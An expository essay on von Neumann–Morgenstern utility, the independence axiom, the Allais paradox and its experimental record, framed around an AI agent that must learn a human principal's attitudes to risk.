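# Allais, Ellsberg and risk attitudes that no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility represents

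## Utility numbers and the independence axiom

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each outcome. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a person's choices between gambles follow the average of such numbers, weighted by probability. This average is called expected utility, and a utility function that represents choices this way, the best-known kind, is called a von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utility. Many people choose in ways that no vNM utility represents. Maurice Allais published the first famous examples in 1953, and Daniel Ellsberg added others, with unknown probabilities, in 1961. Economists and philosophers have mostly treated these choices as a puzzle about psychology or rationality. They become a practical problem when somebody builds an AI that chooses for a person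 by maximizing expected utility, because the person may have no vNM utility for the AI to use.

### Why a ranking is not enough

Suppose an AI (the agent) is booking a holiday for a person (the principal) who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. The agent can buy a fixed ticket to Bangkok, or a standby ticket that leads to Cardiff with probability 0.6 and to Amsterdam otherwise. The destinations and their ranking come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015).

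If the agent assigns 1 to Amsterdam, 2 to Bangkok and 3 to Cardiff and takes averages, the standby ticket scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2, which beats Bangkok's 2. If the agent instead assigns 1, 4 and 5, which also match the principal's ranking, the standby ticket scores 3.4 and loses to Bangkok's 4.

The standby ticket is a lottery, meaning a list of outcomes with a known probability for each. A sure thing is also a lottery, with one outcome at probability 1. Numbers that record only the order of outcomes form an ordinal utility. Any relabelling that keeps the order is just as good, so averages of ordinal numbers mean nothing. In a cardinal utility, the ratios of differences also carry information. If Amsterdam is 1, Bangkok 4 and Cardiff 5, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. The zero and the unit are still conventions, as in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

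*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) starts with any utility function that expresses the ranking of outcomes and extends it to lotteries by averaging, which gives the agent a complete set of preferences over lotteries. But those preferences depend on which numbers were picked. The agent flies standby with 1, 2, 3 but not with 1, 4, 5, and nothing in the principal's ranking favours either set.

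People who fine-tune language models face the same gap, since they mostly ask annotators which of two responses is better and not by how much. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm using only such comparisons can always find the model its developer would most prefer. In their example, one model wins on two of three prompts through better spelling and style, improvements worth 0.2 each. Counting wins selects it, wrongly, over a rival that removes a dangerous medical error on the third prompt, an improvement worth 100.

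According to Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, economists rebuilt their subject on preferences alone in the 1930s and 1940s and thought they had eliminated cardinal utility for good. Von Neumann and Morgenstern reintroduced it almost immediately, using lotteries.

### The four axioms and the theorem

Write $L \succsim M$ when the principal finds lottery $L$ at least as good as lottery $M$, and $L \sim M$ when she finds them equally good. Write $\alpha L + (1-\alpha)N$ for the mixture that gives $L$ with probability $\alpha$ and $N$ otherwise. The four axioms are:

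- Completeness: for any two lotteries, $L \succsim M$ or $M \succsim L$ (or both).
- Transitivity: if $L \succsim M$ and $M \succsim N$, then $L \succsim N$.
- Continuity: if $L \succsim M \succsim N$, then some probability $p$ makes $pL + (1-p)N \sim M$.
- Independence: for any $N$ and any $\alpha$ above 0 and up to 1, $L \succsim M$ exactly when $\alpha L + (1-\alpha)N \succsim \alpha M + (1-\alpha)N$.

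Now take a finite set of outcomes $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the probabilities that $L$ and $M$ give to $x_i$. The vNM theorem is that the principal's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function $u$ on outcomes such that

$$L \succsim M \iff \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i) \;\ge\; \sum_i q_i\,u(x_i).$$

The sums are the expected utilities of the two lotteries. Any other function $v$ whose expected values rank all lotteries the same way has the form $v = a\,u + b$ with $a$ positive. Multiplying the scale 0, ¾, 1 by 4 and adding 1 gives 1, 4, 5, so these two scales represent the same preferences. The scale 1, 2, 3 can't be obtained this way, and it ranks some lotteries differently.

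The mathematics is not in dispute. *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (2018) gives a machine-checked proof that the axioms are necessary and sufficient for an expected-utility representation, and Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, gives another in Lean 4, a program that verifies every step of a proof. Li remarks in passing that the uniqueness result fits the idea of utility as an ordinal concept. This is a mistake, because the result allows only changes of zero and unit, while an ordinal utility can be changed in any way that preserves the order.

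Continuity requires people to accept a small enough chance of death for £10. As Stefánsson points out in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, people who say they would refuse any such chance would presumably still cross a road to pick up a £10 note. Stefánsson also lists a condition that authors often forget, the reduction of compound lotteries. It requires that a prize for tossing three heads in a row be as good as the same prize for drawing the one yellow ball among eight, since the chance is 1/8 either way. Defining a lottery as a list of outcomes and probabilities implicitly assumes this condition.

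Completeness is probably the least realistic of the four axioms. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that the preference data used to align AI systems hide this problem, because annotators must always pick one option and cannot answer that the two are incomparable. That objection is fair, but it is separate from the problem Allais and Ellsberg raise, since the people who make the choices they describe have quite definite preferences. Most theories that try to accommodate those preferences give up independence but keep completeness and transitivity, so we assume both from here on.

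### Measuring a utility, and what independence adds

The agent can find Bangkok's utility by asking the principal about lotteries, a method that Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926, before von Neumann and Morgenstern. In a procedure called the standard gamble, the agent assigns Amsterdam utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1, then offers the principal a choice between Bangkok for sure and a lottery that yields Cardiff with probability $p$ and Amsterdam otherwise. The agent adjusts $p$ until the principal finds the two equally good. If she settles at $p = 3/4$, Bangkok's utility is ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = ¾. A high utility for Bangkok means that she would give it up for a chance at Cardiff only if the risk of getting Amsterdam were small. The standby ticket offers Cardiff with probability only 0.6, so the agent should buy the ticket to Bangkok.

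The argument so far has relied mainly on continuity. Independence is needed when Bangkok is one possible result among several. Take a lottery with a 30% chance of Cardiff, 40% of Bangkok and 30% of Amsterdam. The principal finds Bangkok exactly as good as its standard gamble, so by independence she must also be indifferent to replacing Bangkok with that gamble in the larger lottery, leaving the other 60% of the probability unchanged. After the swap only Cardiff and Amsterdam remain, and the chance of Cardiff is 0.3 + 0.4 × ¾ = 0.6. The original lottery is therefore exactly as good as the standby ticket.

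The general proof is this swap, repeated. Replace every outcome $x_i$ by a gamble between the best and the worst outcome that gives the best with probability $u(x_i)$. The whole lottery turns into a single gamble that gives the best outcome with probability

$$\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$$

and the worst outcome otherwise. A higher chance of the best outcome is better (this follows from independence as well), so the sum ranks the lotteries.

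Each probability appears in that sum once, multiplied by a constant, which is what it means for preference to be linear in probability. Moving one percentage point of probability from Amsterdam to Cardiff raises expected utility by 0.01, whether the chance of Cardiff starts at 0%, 50% or 99%. People who make the Allais choices seem to give extra weight to the percentage point that raises a 99% chance to certainty.

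Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies independence, as Stefánsson shows in one line. Suppose one lottery gives $A$ with probability $p$, another gives $B$ with probability $p$, and both give $C$ with probability $q$. The term $q\,u(C)$ appears in both expected utilities and cancels when they are compared, so the principal's opinion of $C$ doesn't affect the ranking.

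The standard gamble can mislead the agent because it produces a utility number even when the principal violates independence. Such a principal will still be indifferent between Bangkok and some lottery over the two extremes. The number describes only that indifference, and the agent is justified in applying it to other lotteries only if independence holds.

### Risk aversion is not a violation

None of this requires the principal to be neutral about risk in money. Suppose she has £10,000, that her utility for wealth is its square root, and that somebody offers her an even chance of winning or losing £5,000. The bet is fair because it leaves her wealth at £10,000 on average. Her expected utility is ½√5,000 + ½√15,000, or about 96.6, if she accepts and √10,000 = 100 if she declines, so she declines.

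A sure wealth of about £9,330 has a utility of 96.6. This is the bet's certainty equivalent, the sure amount she finds exactly as good as the bet. It is £670 below the average result, so she would pay up to £670 to escape the bet.

The cause is the curvature of the square root. Each extra pound adds less utility than the pound before, so the £5,000 she might lose matters more to her than the £5,000 she might win. A utility function that curves upwards makes a person seek risk instead, and a single function can curve both ways. According to Stefánsson, Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage explained in 1948 why the same people buy lottery tickets and insure their houses by proposing that their utility curves upwards over small sums and downwards over large ones.

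An agent that sees its principal insure everything and refuse every fair bet has no evidence that the principal violates expected utility. Any single choice between two different lotteries fits some utility function, so showing a violation takes a set of choices that no single function fits.

### The sure-thing principle

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory treats probabilities as given, but for most decisions nobody supplies them. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage built a theory that derives them from the person's own preferences. He replaced lotteries with acts, which assign an outcome to each possible state of the world without attaching probabilities to the states.

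Savage's motivating story, which Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, quote in full, concerns a businessman who is thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew that the Democrat was going to win, and he would buy if he knew that the Republican was. So he should buy now, without knowing. Baccelli and Hartmann note that Savage kept "sure-thing principle" as a loose name for the idea behind two of his formal axioms. Almost everyone since has used it for just one of them, which concerns four acts and an event $E$:

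| | if $E$ happens | if $E$ does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| $f$ | X | Z |
| $g$ | Y | Z |
| $f'$ | X | W |
| $g'$ | Y | W |

If the principal finds $g$ at least as good as $f$, she must find $g'$ at least as good as $f'$. States in which two acts give the same result do not affect the choice between them.

The sure-thing principle has the same motivation as independence, but the two differ in what counts as a shared part. Suppose one act pays £100 if a fair die lands on 5 or 6, and another pays £100 if it lands on 1 or 2. As lotteries, both contain a one-third chance of £100, which independence allows us to cancel when comparing them. The sure-thing principle doesn't allow this, because there is no state in which both acts pay £100. Deriving independence from the sure-thing principle requires a further premise, that preferences depend only on the probability of each outcome and not on which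 states produce it.

When the probabilities are known, that premise is hard to reject, and the two conditions are nearly equivalent. Independence has no lotteries to apply to when the probabilities are unknown, but the sure-thing principle still constrains choice, and Ellsberg's examples challenge it in this setting.

### Three questions about "the principal's utility"

The phrase "the principal's utility" can mean several things, and a principal may have one of them without the others. It helps to ask separately:

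1. The ranking question: is there any function $V$ on lotteries with $V(L) \ge V(M)$ exactly when $L \succsim M$?
2. The expectation question: is there a utility of outcomes whose expected value ranks the lotteries?
3. The strength question: is there a cardinal utility of outcomes in some other sense, for instance one that measures how much better the principal finds one sure outcome than another?

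*On The Independence Axiom*, a forum essay that argues against the axiom, points out that a function ranking lotteries by preference can exist without independence. By a theorem of Gérard Debreu, completeness, transitivity and a suitably strong form of continuity are enough. For lotteries over money, the ranking function can usually be the certainty equivalent, which is the sure sum exactly as good as the lottery. The agent then picks the lottery with the largest certainty equivalent.

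Continuity matters here. A principal who always minimizes her chance of death and considers money only to break ties has complete and transitive preferences, but no assignment of single real numbers to lotteries represents them.

An agent with a ranking function can choose from any menu, even if its principal violates independence. Expected utility requires fewer measurements, though, because the agent measures the utility of each outcome once and calculates the value of every lottery from those utilities. A ranking function alone may have a separate value for each of infinitely many lotteries.

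The vNM theorem settles the expectation question: yes if the principal satisfies all four axioms, and otherwise no.

Whether vNM utilities measure strength of preference is contested, even for a principal who satisfies every axiom. The encyclopedia entry *Utility, Von Neumann-Morgenstern* holds that vNM utility is cardinal only through the probabilities in lotteries. Stefánsson illustrates a related criticism of expected utility with two people who both insist that going from £0 to £50 is as big an improvement for them as going from £50 to £100. One accepts an even bet of £100, and the other refuses it because she detests gambling. Expected utility theory has to give the refuser a curved utility for money, although by her own account its value to her is linear. Economists have traditionally replied that a utility function only summarizes choices, so there is no further fact it could misrepresent.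 That reply is adequate for predicting choices, but less satisfactory for an agent trying to learn what its principal cares about.

Researchers can also look for strength of preference without lotteries. Franz Alt gave a construction of this sort in 1936, and Whitfill and Slocum more recently used a related method, collecting over 25,000 judgments of how much annotators would pay for a better response. They assume that utility is linear in money, so that a £5 improvement is worth five £1 improvements. They train the model to maximize the average score and prove that, with enough data, this selects the developer's favourite model. But the proof covers only developers whose preferences satisfy independence. For other developers, the average could rank the models wrongly even if the scores measured strength of preference perfectly.

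## The Allais choices and how often people make them

Allais's first example consists of two decisions. His own prizes were 100 and 500 million French francs, and later researchers often changed them to $1 million and $5 million. In the first decision the principal chooses between:

- A: $1 million for sure
- B: $5 million with probability 0.10, $1 million with probability 0.89, and nothing with probability 0.01

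In the second she chooses between:

- C: $1 million with probability 0.11, and otherwise nothing
- D: $5 million with probability 0.10, and otherwise nothing

Many people choose A and D. Because A guarantees a prize, even a 1% risk of winning nothing seems foolish. In the second decision they will probably win nothing either way, and a 10% chance is almost as good as 11%, so they may as well try for the larger prize. Each choice looks sensible, but no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function fits both.

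### The contradiction, line by line

Let $u(0)$, $u(1)$ and $u(5)$ be the principal's utilities for nothing, $1 million and $5 million. If she maximizes expected utility, choosing A over B means that

$$u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.89\,u(1) + 0.01\,u(0).$$

Subtracting $0.89\,u(1)$ from both sides gives

$$0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0).$$

Choosing D over C means that

$$0.10\,u(5) + 0.90\,u(0) > 0.11\,u(1) + 0.89\,u(0).$$

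Subtracting $0.89\,u(0)$ from both sides gives

$$0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0) > 0.11\,u(1),$$

which contradicts the second line.

The derivation assumes nothing about the shape of $u$, so a more sharply curved function cannot represent both choices either. If $u(0) = 0$ and $u(5) = 1$, choosing A over B requires $u(1)$ to be above 10/11, and choosing D over C requires it to be below 10/11. A principal cautious enough to take A should therefore also take C.

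It helps to imagine that a draw from 100 numbered tickets settles each lottery:

| | ticket 1 | tickets 2–11 | tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Tickets 12–100 give the same result under A as under B, and the same result under C as under D. The principal should therefore ignore them, according to the sure-thing principle, and the two decisions are identical on the other eleven tickets. Economists call the pattern of choosing A and D the common consequence effect, because changing the shared result from $1 million to nothing changes people's choices.

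Mongin (2018), in *The Allais Paradox*, shows how the example bears on independence. Let $l$ be a lottery that gives $5 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. Then B is an 11% chance of $l$ mixed with an 89% chance of $1 million, and D is an 11% chance of $l$ mixed with an 89% chance of nothing. Under independence, both decisions depend only on whether $1 million is better than $l$. Mongin notes that the step from B to this two-stage version relies on the reduction of compound lotteries, so one could blame that assumption instead. Most decision theorists blame independence, partly because the alternative theories are easier to develop if they keep the reduction.

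### The common ratio effect

In Allais's second example, a person chooses between 100 million francs for sure and a 98% chance of 500 million, and then between a 1% chance of 100 million and a 0.98% chance of 500 million. Dividing every chance of winning in the first pair by 100 gives the second pair (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022, *How common is the common-ratio effect?*). A person can prefer the sure 100 million in the first pair and the 0.98% chance of 500 million in the second.

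The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published a better-known version in 1979, with prizes in Israeli pounds. In their experiment 80% of subjects preferred 3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of 4,000, and 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Let $u(0) = 0$. The first preference means that

$$u(3000) > 0.80\,u(4000),$$

and the second that

$$0.20\,u(4000) > 0.25\,u(3000).$$

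Multiplying the second line by 4 gives $0.80\,u(4000) > u(3000)$, which contradicts the first line. The second pair is the first pair mixed with a 75% chance of nothing, so independence requires the same preference in both.

### Fanning out

The probability triangle is a diagram that shows what the two effects have in common. It has a right angle at the bottom left, and each point in it is a lottery over Allais's three outcomes. The distance to the right is the probability of nothing, the height is the probability of $5 million, and the remaining probability is that of $1 million. A is at the right angle, and B is 0.01 to the right of A and 0.10 higher. C is on the bottom edge, 0.89 to the right of A, and D is 0.01 to the right of C and 0.10 higher. The line from A to B is therefore parallel to the line from C to D.

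Now add the principal's indifference curves, which connect lotteries she finds equally good. They slope upwards, because a higher chance of $5 million has to make up for a higher chance of nothing. A steep curve means caution: she wants a lot of the first in return for a little of the second. Under expected utility the slope is

$$\frac{u(1) - u(0)}{u(5) - u(1)}$$

at every point, so the curves are parallel straight lines. If they are steeper than the line from A to B, she prefers A to B and also C to D. If they are flatter, she prefers B and D.

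A principal who chooses A and D must have steep curves near A and flatter ones near C, so the curves spread out like the ribs of a fan. The economist Mark Machina proposed in 1982 that this "fanning out" is general, with people becoming more averse to risk as the lotteries they face improve. The hypothesis also covers the common ratio effect, because the line between the scaled-down lotteries is parallel to the line between the original two, only shorter. Somebody who chooses B and C has curves that fan in, which violates expected utility just as much.

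Machina also showed that if the principal's ranking function is smooth, it is almost linear in the probabilities near any one lottery, so she ranks small changes to that lottery nearly as if she had a vNM utility. But this "local utility" differs between A and C, so an agent that measures it near A and uses it near C will choose wrongly.

### What Allais meant, and how Savage changed his mind

Mongin argues that Allais meant his example to support a claim about "the rational man", as opposed to "the real man". Allais devised it around the time of a conference in Paris in May 1952, where Savage and the economist Paul Samuelson defended expected utility and Allais led the opposition. He claimed that very prudent people, including some who know the probability calculus, choose A and D and are not being irrational. In his view, certainty has a special advantage when the sums are large compared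 with a person's fortune. Most textbooks instead present the example as evidence that real people do not maximize expected utility. According to Mongin, Kahneman and Tversky were mainly responsible for turning it into a purely empirical refutation.

Savage reports in *The Foundations of Statistics* that he first preferred A and D himself, in a version with prizes of $500,000 and $2.5 million. He then imagined the hundred tickets and saw that tickets 12–100 could make no difference to either decision, so he asked himself whether he would give up an outright gift of $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of $2.5 million. He would not, so he kept A and switched from D to C, although he admitted that he still felt drawn to his original choices. Psychologists later gave experimental subjects a similar chance to reconsider.

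The ticket argument requires only that the two choices match. Someone who would rather gamble with the eleven tickets could keep D and switch from A to B.

### How often people make the Allais choices

Allais sent out a questionnaire in 1952 but published results only in 1979. Among 101 selected respondents, 46% violated expected utility on the main example. Mongin notes that they were not selected by any rigorous principle. In five more careful studies between 1968 and 1979, 27% to 61% of subjects violated expected utility.

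Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, re-analysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox a fragile finding. For each experiment, they tested whether more people chose A and D than chose B and C. More did in 38 experiments (47%), fewer did in 16 (20%), and there was no significant difference in 27 (33%).

Four features of the design matter most. The figures below come from the paper's manuscript, in which Blavatskyy and colleagues used a slightly larger set of 83 experiments.

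One factor is the size of the prizes, particularly when they are hypothetical. Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller put the Allais choices to a large representative sample of the Dutch population. When the prizes were imaginary millions, 49% violated expected utility, compared with 26% when the prizes were real and went up to about $28. Only 4 out of 79 students in a laboratory did so when the prizes were small and imaginary. Across all the experiments, a tenfold increase in hypothetical prizes adds about 4 percentage points to the share choosing A and D.

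The way the lotteries are presented also affects people's choices. When John Conlisk presented the original lotteries as simple lists of probabilities, 44% of participants chose A and D, and 7% chose B and C. When he presented them in three steps, as compound lotteries, the shares were 11% and 17%.

The effect is also more common when the middle prize is close to the top one. Kahneman and Tversky, who recorded one of the highest rates of A and D, used prizes of 2,400 and 2,500 Israeli pounds.

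The effect reverses most reliably when experimenters take probability from the middle prize and split it about evenly between the top prize and winning nothing. In Allais's version, going from A to B takes 11 percentage points from the middle prize and gives 10 to the top prize and 1 to winning nothing. In an experiment by Aurélien Baillon and colleagues with a roughly even split and real prizes of up to $23, 56% made the choices corresponding to B and C, and 3% made those corresponding to A and D.

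These results count against a universal tendency to choose A and D, but they are much weaker evidence for expected utility, which rules out both that pattern and its reverse. In Baillon's experiment, 59% of the subjects violated it. A study can also find "no paradox" despite many violations, because the finding means only that the two kinds are about equally common. In one small experiment by Colin Camerer, 30% violated expected utility in each direction, compared with the 25% that coin tosses would have produced.

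The effect of real money is hard to judge. In the pooled data, B and C slightly outnumber A and D when the prizes are real, but many of the experiments with real prizes also split the probability evenly, which by itself favours B and C. Almost none of them offered more than about $100, and nobody has observed a large group of people choosing between real millions.

The common ratio effect is more frequent. Blavatskyy and colleagues re-analysed 143 experimental designs from 39 articles and found the standard effect in 85 (59%), no significant effect in 43 (30%) and the reverse in 15 (10%). The ratio itself had the strongest influence, and they estimate that cutting it from the typical 0.25 to Allais's 0.01 would add about 13 percentage points to the share of people who show the effect. Simple presentation and a middle prize close to the top one favoured this effect as well.

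### Certainty, or the chance of nothing

Kahneman and Tversky explained the Allais choices by a certainty effect, a special attraction to sure outcomes. Incekara-Hafalir, Kim and Stecher (2020), in *Is the Allais Paradox Due to Appeal of Certainty*, pointed out a rival explanation. A is the only one of the four lotteries that is certain, but it is also the only one that cannot leave the principal with nothing, so people may be choosing it to avoid getting zero.

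To separate the two explanations, they gave 96 participants six choices. In each, both options paid the same sum with probability 0.89. With the remaining probability of 0.11, the safe option paid $8, while the risky one paid $10 with probability 0.10 and nothing with probability 0.01. The shared sum was $0, $5, $8, $10, $16 or $20. An expected-utility maximizer makes the same choice all six times. Someone attracted to certainty takes the safe option only when the shared sum is $8, because that is the only case in which its payoff is certain. Someone who wants to avoid any chance of getting nothing takes the safe option every time except when the shared sum is $0, because both options then carry that chance.

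About half of the participants (52%) made choices consistent with expected utility. The zero-avoiding pattern appeared in 14% of participants, compared with the 1.6% expected from random choice. Nobody showed the certainty pattern, and no other pattern occurred more than three times. This is decent evidence against the certainty effect at these stakes, although the 14% is only 13 people, and one mistake in six choices is enough to stop a participant from matching a pattern.

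A very low utility for getting nothing cannot explain the zero effect, since it would make a person choose the safe option all six times. These people seem to care about whether zero is possible at all. An agent would have to treat a principal who loves certainty differently from one who avoids zero. The first will pay to remove the last bit of risk from any lottery, while the second may accept a good deal of risk as long as she is sure to get something.

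### How noise can mimic a violation

People often answer the same question differently when an experimenter repeats it, even soon afterward. Such errors can produce a common ratio effect in someone whose underlying preferences satisfy expected utility.

A principal with $u(0) = 0$, $u(3000) = 0.85$ and $u(4000) = 1$ prefers a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000 by 0.85 − 0.80 = 0.05. In the scaled-down pair, she prefers a 25% chance of 3,000 to a 20% chance of 4,000, but only by 0.0125. If a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 disturbs each comparison, she takes the sure 3,000 about 84% of the time. She takes the safer option in the scaled-down pair only 60% of the time, because the difference there is four times smaller. If the two errors are independent, she shows the common ratio pattern in 34% of trials and the reverse pattern in fewer than 10%. An experimenter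 who tested a thousand people like her would report a strong common ratio effect.

Graham Loomes had warned of this problem in 2005. It is less serious for the original Allais lotteries, because A and B differ in expected utility by the same amount as C and D. Errors of equal size then produce equal numbers of violations in both directions. Errors can still create an imbalance if they are smaller when one option is certain.

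McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid the problem by asking people for sums of money instead of choices. With the prizes above, they would ask the principal what sum for sure is exactly as good as an 80% chance of 4,000, and what sum, received with probability 0.25, is exactly as good as a 20% chance of 4,000. Under expected utility the two sums are equal, while a real common ratio preference makes the second larger. Errors that raise each answer as often as they lower it should not make either sum larger on the whole. In an online experiment with 900 participants, they found no evidence of a systematic common ratio preference. Individuals differed considerably, though, and those whose valuations showed the effect also tended to show it in their choices.

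### The reply

In *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) first object to the model of noise. If an independent error disturbs the value of every lottery, then on any given occasion the principal is almost certainly not maximizing expected utility. If instead her utility function fluctuates, so that $u(3000)$ is 0.85 one day and 0.78 the next, dividing the probabilities by four shrinks the error along with the difference. She then takes the safer option equally often in both pairs, so this kind of noise cannot produce the effect.

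They also show that valuations have their own bias. If the error is in utility and the utility function is curved, converting the error into money stretches it more in one direction than the other, which shifts the average answer. They prove that an expected-utility maximizer with suitable curvature and errors could produce any pair of average valuations. Counting how often the second sum exceeds the first avoids the curvature problem, but the result depends on how the errors in the two answers are correlated.

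Their alternative is a "strong" test of paired choices. The usual test rejects expected utility if people take the safer option more often in the first pair than in the scaled-down pair, but the strong test rejects it only if the majority choice differs between the pairs. The noisy principal above passes the strong test because she takes the safer option more than half the time in both pairs (84% and 60%). Kahneman and Tversky's subjects fail it, since they took the safer option 80% of the time in the first pair and 35% in the second. The strong test is unbiased under most of the usual models of noise, but it assumes that errors favour neither option.

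By the strong test, 41% of the 143 designs that Blavatskyy and colleagues collected show the common ratio effect and 7% show the reverse. In McGranaghan and colleagues' own paired-choice data, the figure is 10% for each.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid attribute much of this gap to the choice of prizes and probabilities. Earlier experimenters concentrated on pairs in which the sure sum was a little below the average value of the gamble, where a reversal is most likely. McGranaghan and colleagues used a wider range. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated the choices of a person who follows prospect theory, one of the theories economists use to fit the Allais pattern, over 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. The common ratio effect appeared in only 383 of them, or 10.5%.

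The simulation explains why the effect might appear in only 10% of designs. It doesn't explain why the reverse effect is equally common, because the simulated person never shows it. So the older experiments are good evidence that many people violate expected utility in one region of prizes and probabilities, but the newer data are good evidence against a general tendency in that direction. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) measured the common ratio and common consequence effects over a wide range of parameters. They found regularities that no prominent model explains, including the leading alternatives to expected utility.

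### One principal

An agent acting for one person needs to know her preferences, and it can learn little about them from averages. If half a population fans out and the other half fans in, the average may show no effect even though everybody violates expected utility. The average effect can also be strong when many people satisfy expected utility. Kahneman and Tversky's percentages imply that at least 45% of their subjects made both of the conflicting choices, but we can't tell from them how many of those subjects would have made the same choices again.

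Asking the principal once about each pair is not enough. The noisy expected-utility maximizer above would show the common ratio pattern about a third of the time, and an agent that took her answers at face value would attribute to her an attitude to risk that she doesn't have. The agent could apply the strong test to her alone by repeating the questions, with varied prizes so that she doesn't just remember her answers, but it would need many repetitions. In the scaled-down pair she prefers the safer option but picks it only 60% of the time, so there is nearly a one-in-three chance that she would pick the riskier option more often over five repetitions, and still about a one-in-six chance over 25.

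Questions about the original Allais lotteries avoid the bias that scaling down creates, and valuations are a further check, with different weaknesses. If the principal still chooses A and D by a clear margin, the agent should stop looking for a better estimate of her vNM utility, because no vNM utility represents her preferences.

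## Rescuing expected utility by redescribing outcomes

The proof that no vNM utility fits the choices of both A and D assumes that winning nothing is the same outcome in every lottery. Many philosophers reject that assumption. A principal who takes B and wins nothing has passed up a sure million, and she may feel much worse than if she had taken D and won nothing, which was likely anyway. If "nothing, having passed up a sure million" is a different outcome from plain "nothing", the two can have different utilities, and a vNM utility can fit both choices.

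### How bad the disappointment must be

Suppose the principal's utilities are 0 for plain nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million. She should choose D, which is worth 0.10 × 2 = 0.20, over C, which is worth 0.11. But if B's empty outcome were plain nothing, B would be worth 0.20 + 0.89 = 1.09 and would beat A, which is worth 1. Now let B's empty outcome lie $d$ units below plain nothing. She prefers A if

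$$1 > 0.10 \times 2 + 0.89 \times 1 - 0.01\,d,$$

which means that $d$ is greater than 9. The disappointment has only a 1% chance of happening, so it has to be enormous to outweigh B's lead of 0.09. On this scale it must be more than nine times as bad as getting nothing instead of a million.

The disappointment required shrinks quickly if the principal cares less about the top prize. If $5 million has a utility of only 1.2, B's lead shrinks to 0.01, and $d$ only has to exceed 1. If $5 million has utility $v$, then $d$ must exceed $10v - 11$, and she prefers D to C only if $v$ is above 1.1. When $v$ is just above 1.1, a slight disappointment is enough. The redescription is therefore easy to believe if the extra $4 million adds little to the utility of the first million, but hard to believe if it doubles that utility.

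The argument that she has a vNM utility after all needs three premises:

1. Nothing after passing up a sure million is a different outcome from plain nothing.
2. She finds it enough worse to explain why she chooses A, and D's empty outcome is not bad in the same way.
3. Her preferences over all lotteries on the longer list of outcomes satisfy the four axioms.

Savage's hundred tickets raise a difficulty about D. On ticket 1, B pays nothing where A would have paid a million, and D pays nothing where C would have paid a million. If the principal sees the ticket and regrets the million she would have won, her regret is the same in both cases. D is then worth 0.20 − 0.01$d$, which is less than C's 0.11 exactly when $d$ exceeds 9. In that case she would choose A and C.

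The redescription therefore needs a difference between the two cases. Perhaps she never sees the ticket, so if D pays nothing she can assume that her choice made no difference, because C would have paid on only one of the 90 tickets on which D pays nothing. Or perhaps she minds having turned down a guarantee, which A offers and C doesn't. This would also explain the zero-avoiding participants in Incekara-Hafalir and colleagues' experiment.

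Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, found a more general difficulty when they developed the redescription using the existing formal theories of regret and disappointment. The redescription could preserve the expected-utility axiom or reproduce the Allais choices, but never both. Ticket-by-ticket regret also fails to do both, since it obeys the sure-thing principle and does not produce A and D.

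### When two outcomes may count as different

Redescription looks most natural in an example from Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). A mother has one treat and two children, whom the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calls Abbie and Ben. She would rather toss a coin for the treat than give it to either child outright. If the only outcomes are "Abbie gets it" and "Ben gets it", the expected utility of the toss is the average of their utilities, which cannot be higher than both. The obvious reply is that she cares about fairness, so "Ben gets it after a fair toss" is a better outcome than "Ben gets it because his mother picked him".

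The philosopher John Broome proposed a test for such distinctions in 1991. Schwarz quotes it in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*: two outcomes count as different if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. A difference in fairness passes this test, and so does a difference in disappointment, if the disappointment is a real feeling. The textbook suggests describing the losing outcome in its Allais example as "£0 and considerable frustration".

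But some principals choose A and D without expecting any particular feeling. For them, the two outcomes in which they win nothing differ only in the gamble that led to each. Asking whether that difference can justify a preference is more or less asking whether the Allais choices are rational, so Broome's test can't settle the matter. Someone who already thinks the choices are irrational will treat the two outcomes as the same and conclude that the principal violates expected utility.

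Schwarz would drop Broome's test. Suppose rationality requires indifference between two outcomes, but a person prefers one and pays to get it. Under the test, her utility function must assign both outcomes the same utility, so she violates expected utility theory by paying. Schwarz thinks only her desire is irrational, since paying serves her desires.

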